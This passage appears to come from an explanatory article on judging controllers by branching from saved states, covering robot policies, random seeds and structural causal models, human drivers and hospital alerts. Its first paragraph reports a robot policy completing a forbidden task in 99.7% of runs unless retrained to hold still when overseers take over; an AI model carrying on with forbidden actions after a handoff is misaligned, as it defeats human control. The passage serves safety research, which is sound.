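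When the original policy stayed in control, it completed the forbidden task in 99.7% of runs, averaged over three groups of tasks. A policy that Liu and colleagues trained to hold still instead completed it in 1.3% of runs, with no recorded accidents. Another retrained policy completed the task in 31.9% of runs and had accidents, such as dropping an object, in 19.9%, which a comparison of completed tasks alone would have missed. The researchers checked beforehand that a scripted command to hold still would work from the takeover states, so a handoff that came too late couldn't explain a policy's failure to stop safely.

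A single pair of branches is weak evidence when outcomes depend partly on chance. If the true crash rates from a saved state are 50% and 10%, then 20 runs per controller estimate the difference to within about 26 percentage points, and 200 runs to within about 8. These runs measure each controller's average performance from that state. To find out what would have happened in the original run, researchers would also have to reproduce its chance events.

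Reusing the simulator's random seed, which fixes its sequence of random values, may not be enough to show what would have happened under the other controller. If one controller turns left and meets an extra car, the simulator may use a random value on that car that would otherwise have decided when a traffic light changes. Later events then differ for no meaningful reason. Giving each car and traffic light its own sequence avoids this, but the programmers still have to decide how a random value turns into an outcome, which amounts to choosing a structural causal model. Even with a perfect simulator, then, the answer for a single run depends on the designers' assumptions.

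Branching is harder with human drivers because nobody can reset their memory, and a driver who has already met the pedestrian will be watching for them the second time. Researchers can instead place different drivers in the same saved scene and randomly assign each to take over or stay out. They can then estimate the average effect of taking over for the group, but not the effect for any one driver.

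Hospitals can't restore a patient's earlier condition. They can randomise some low-risk choices, such as whether a clinician sees a borderline alert now or at the next routine check, to learn what such alerts achieve on average. When a patient has died, they can use a structural model to decide which charts to reopen, then rely on doctors to read those charts for information the model's data left out.
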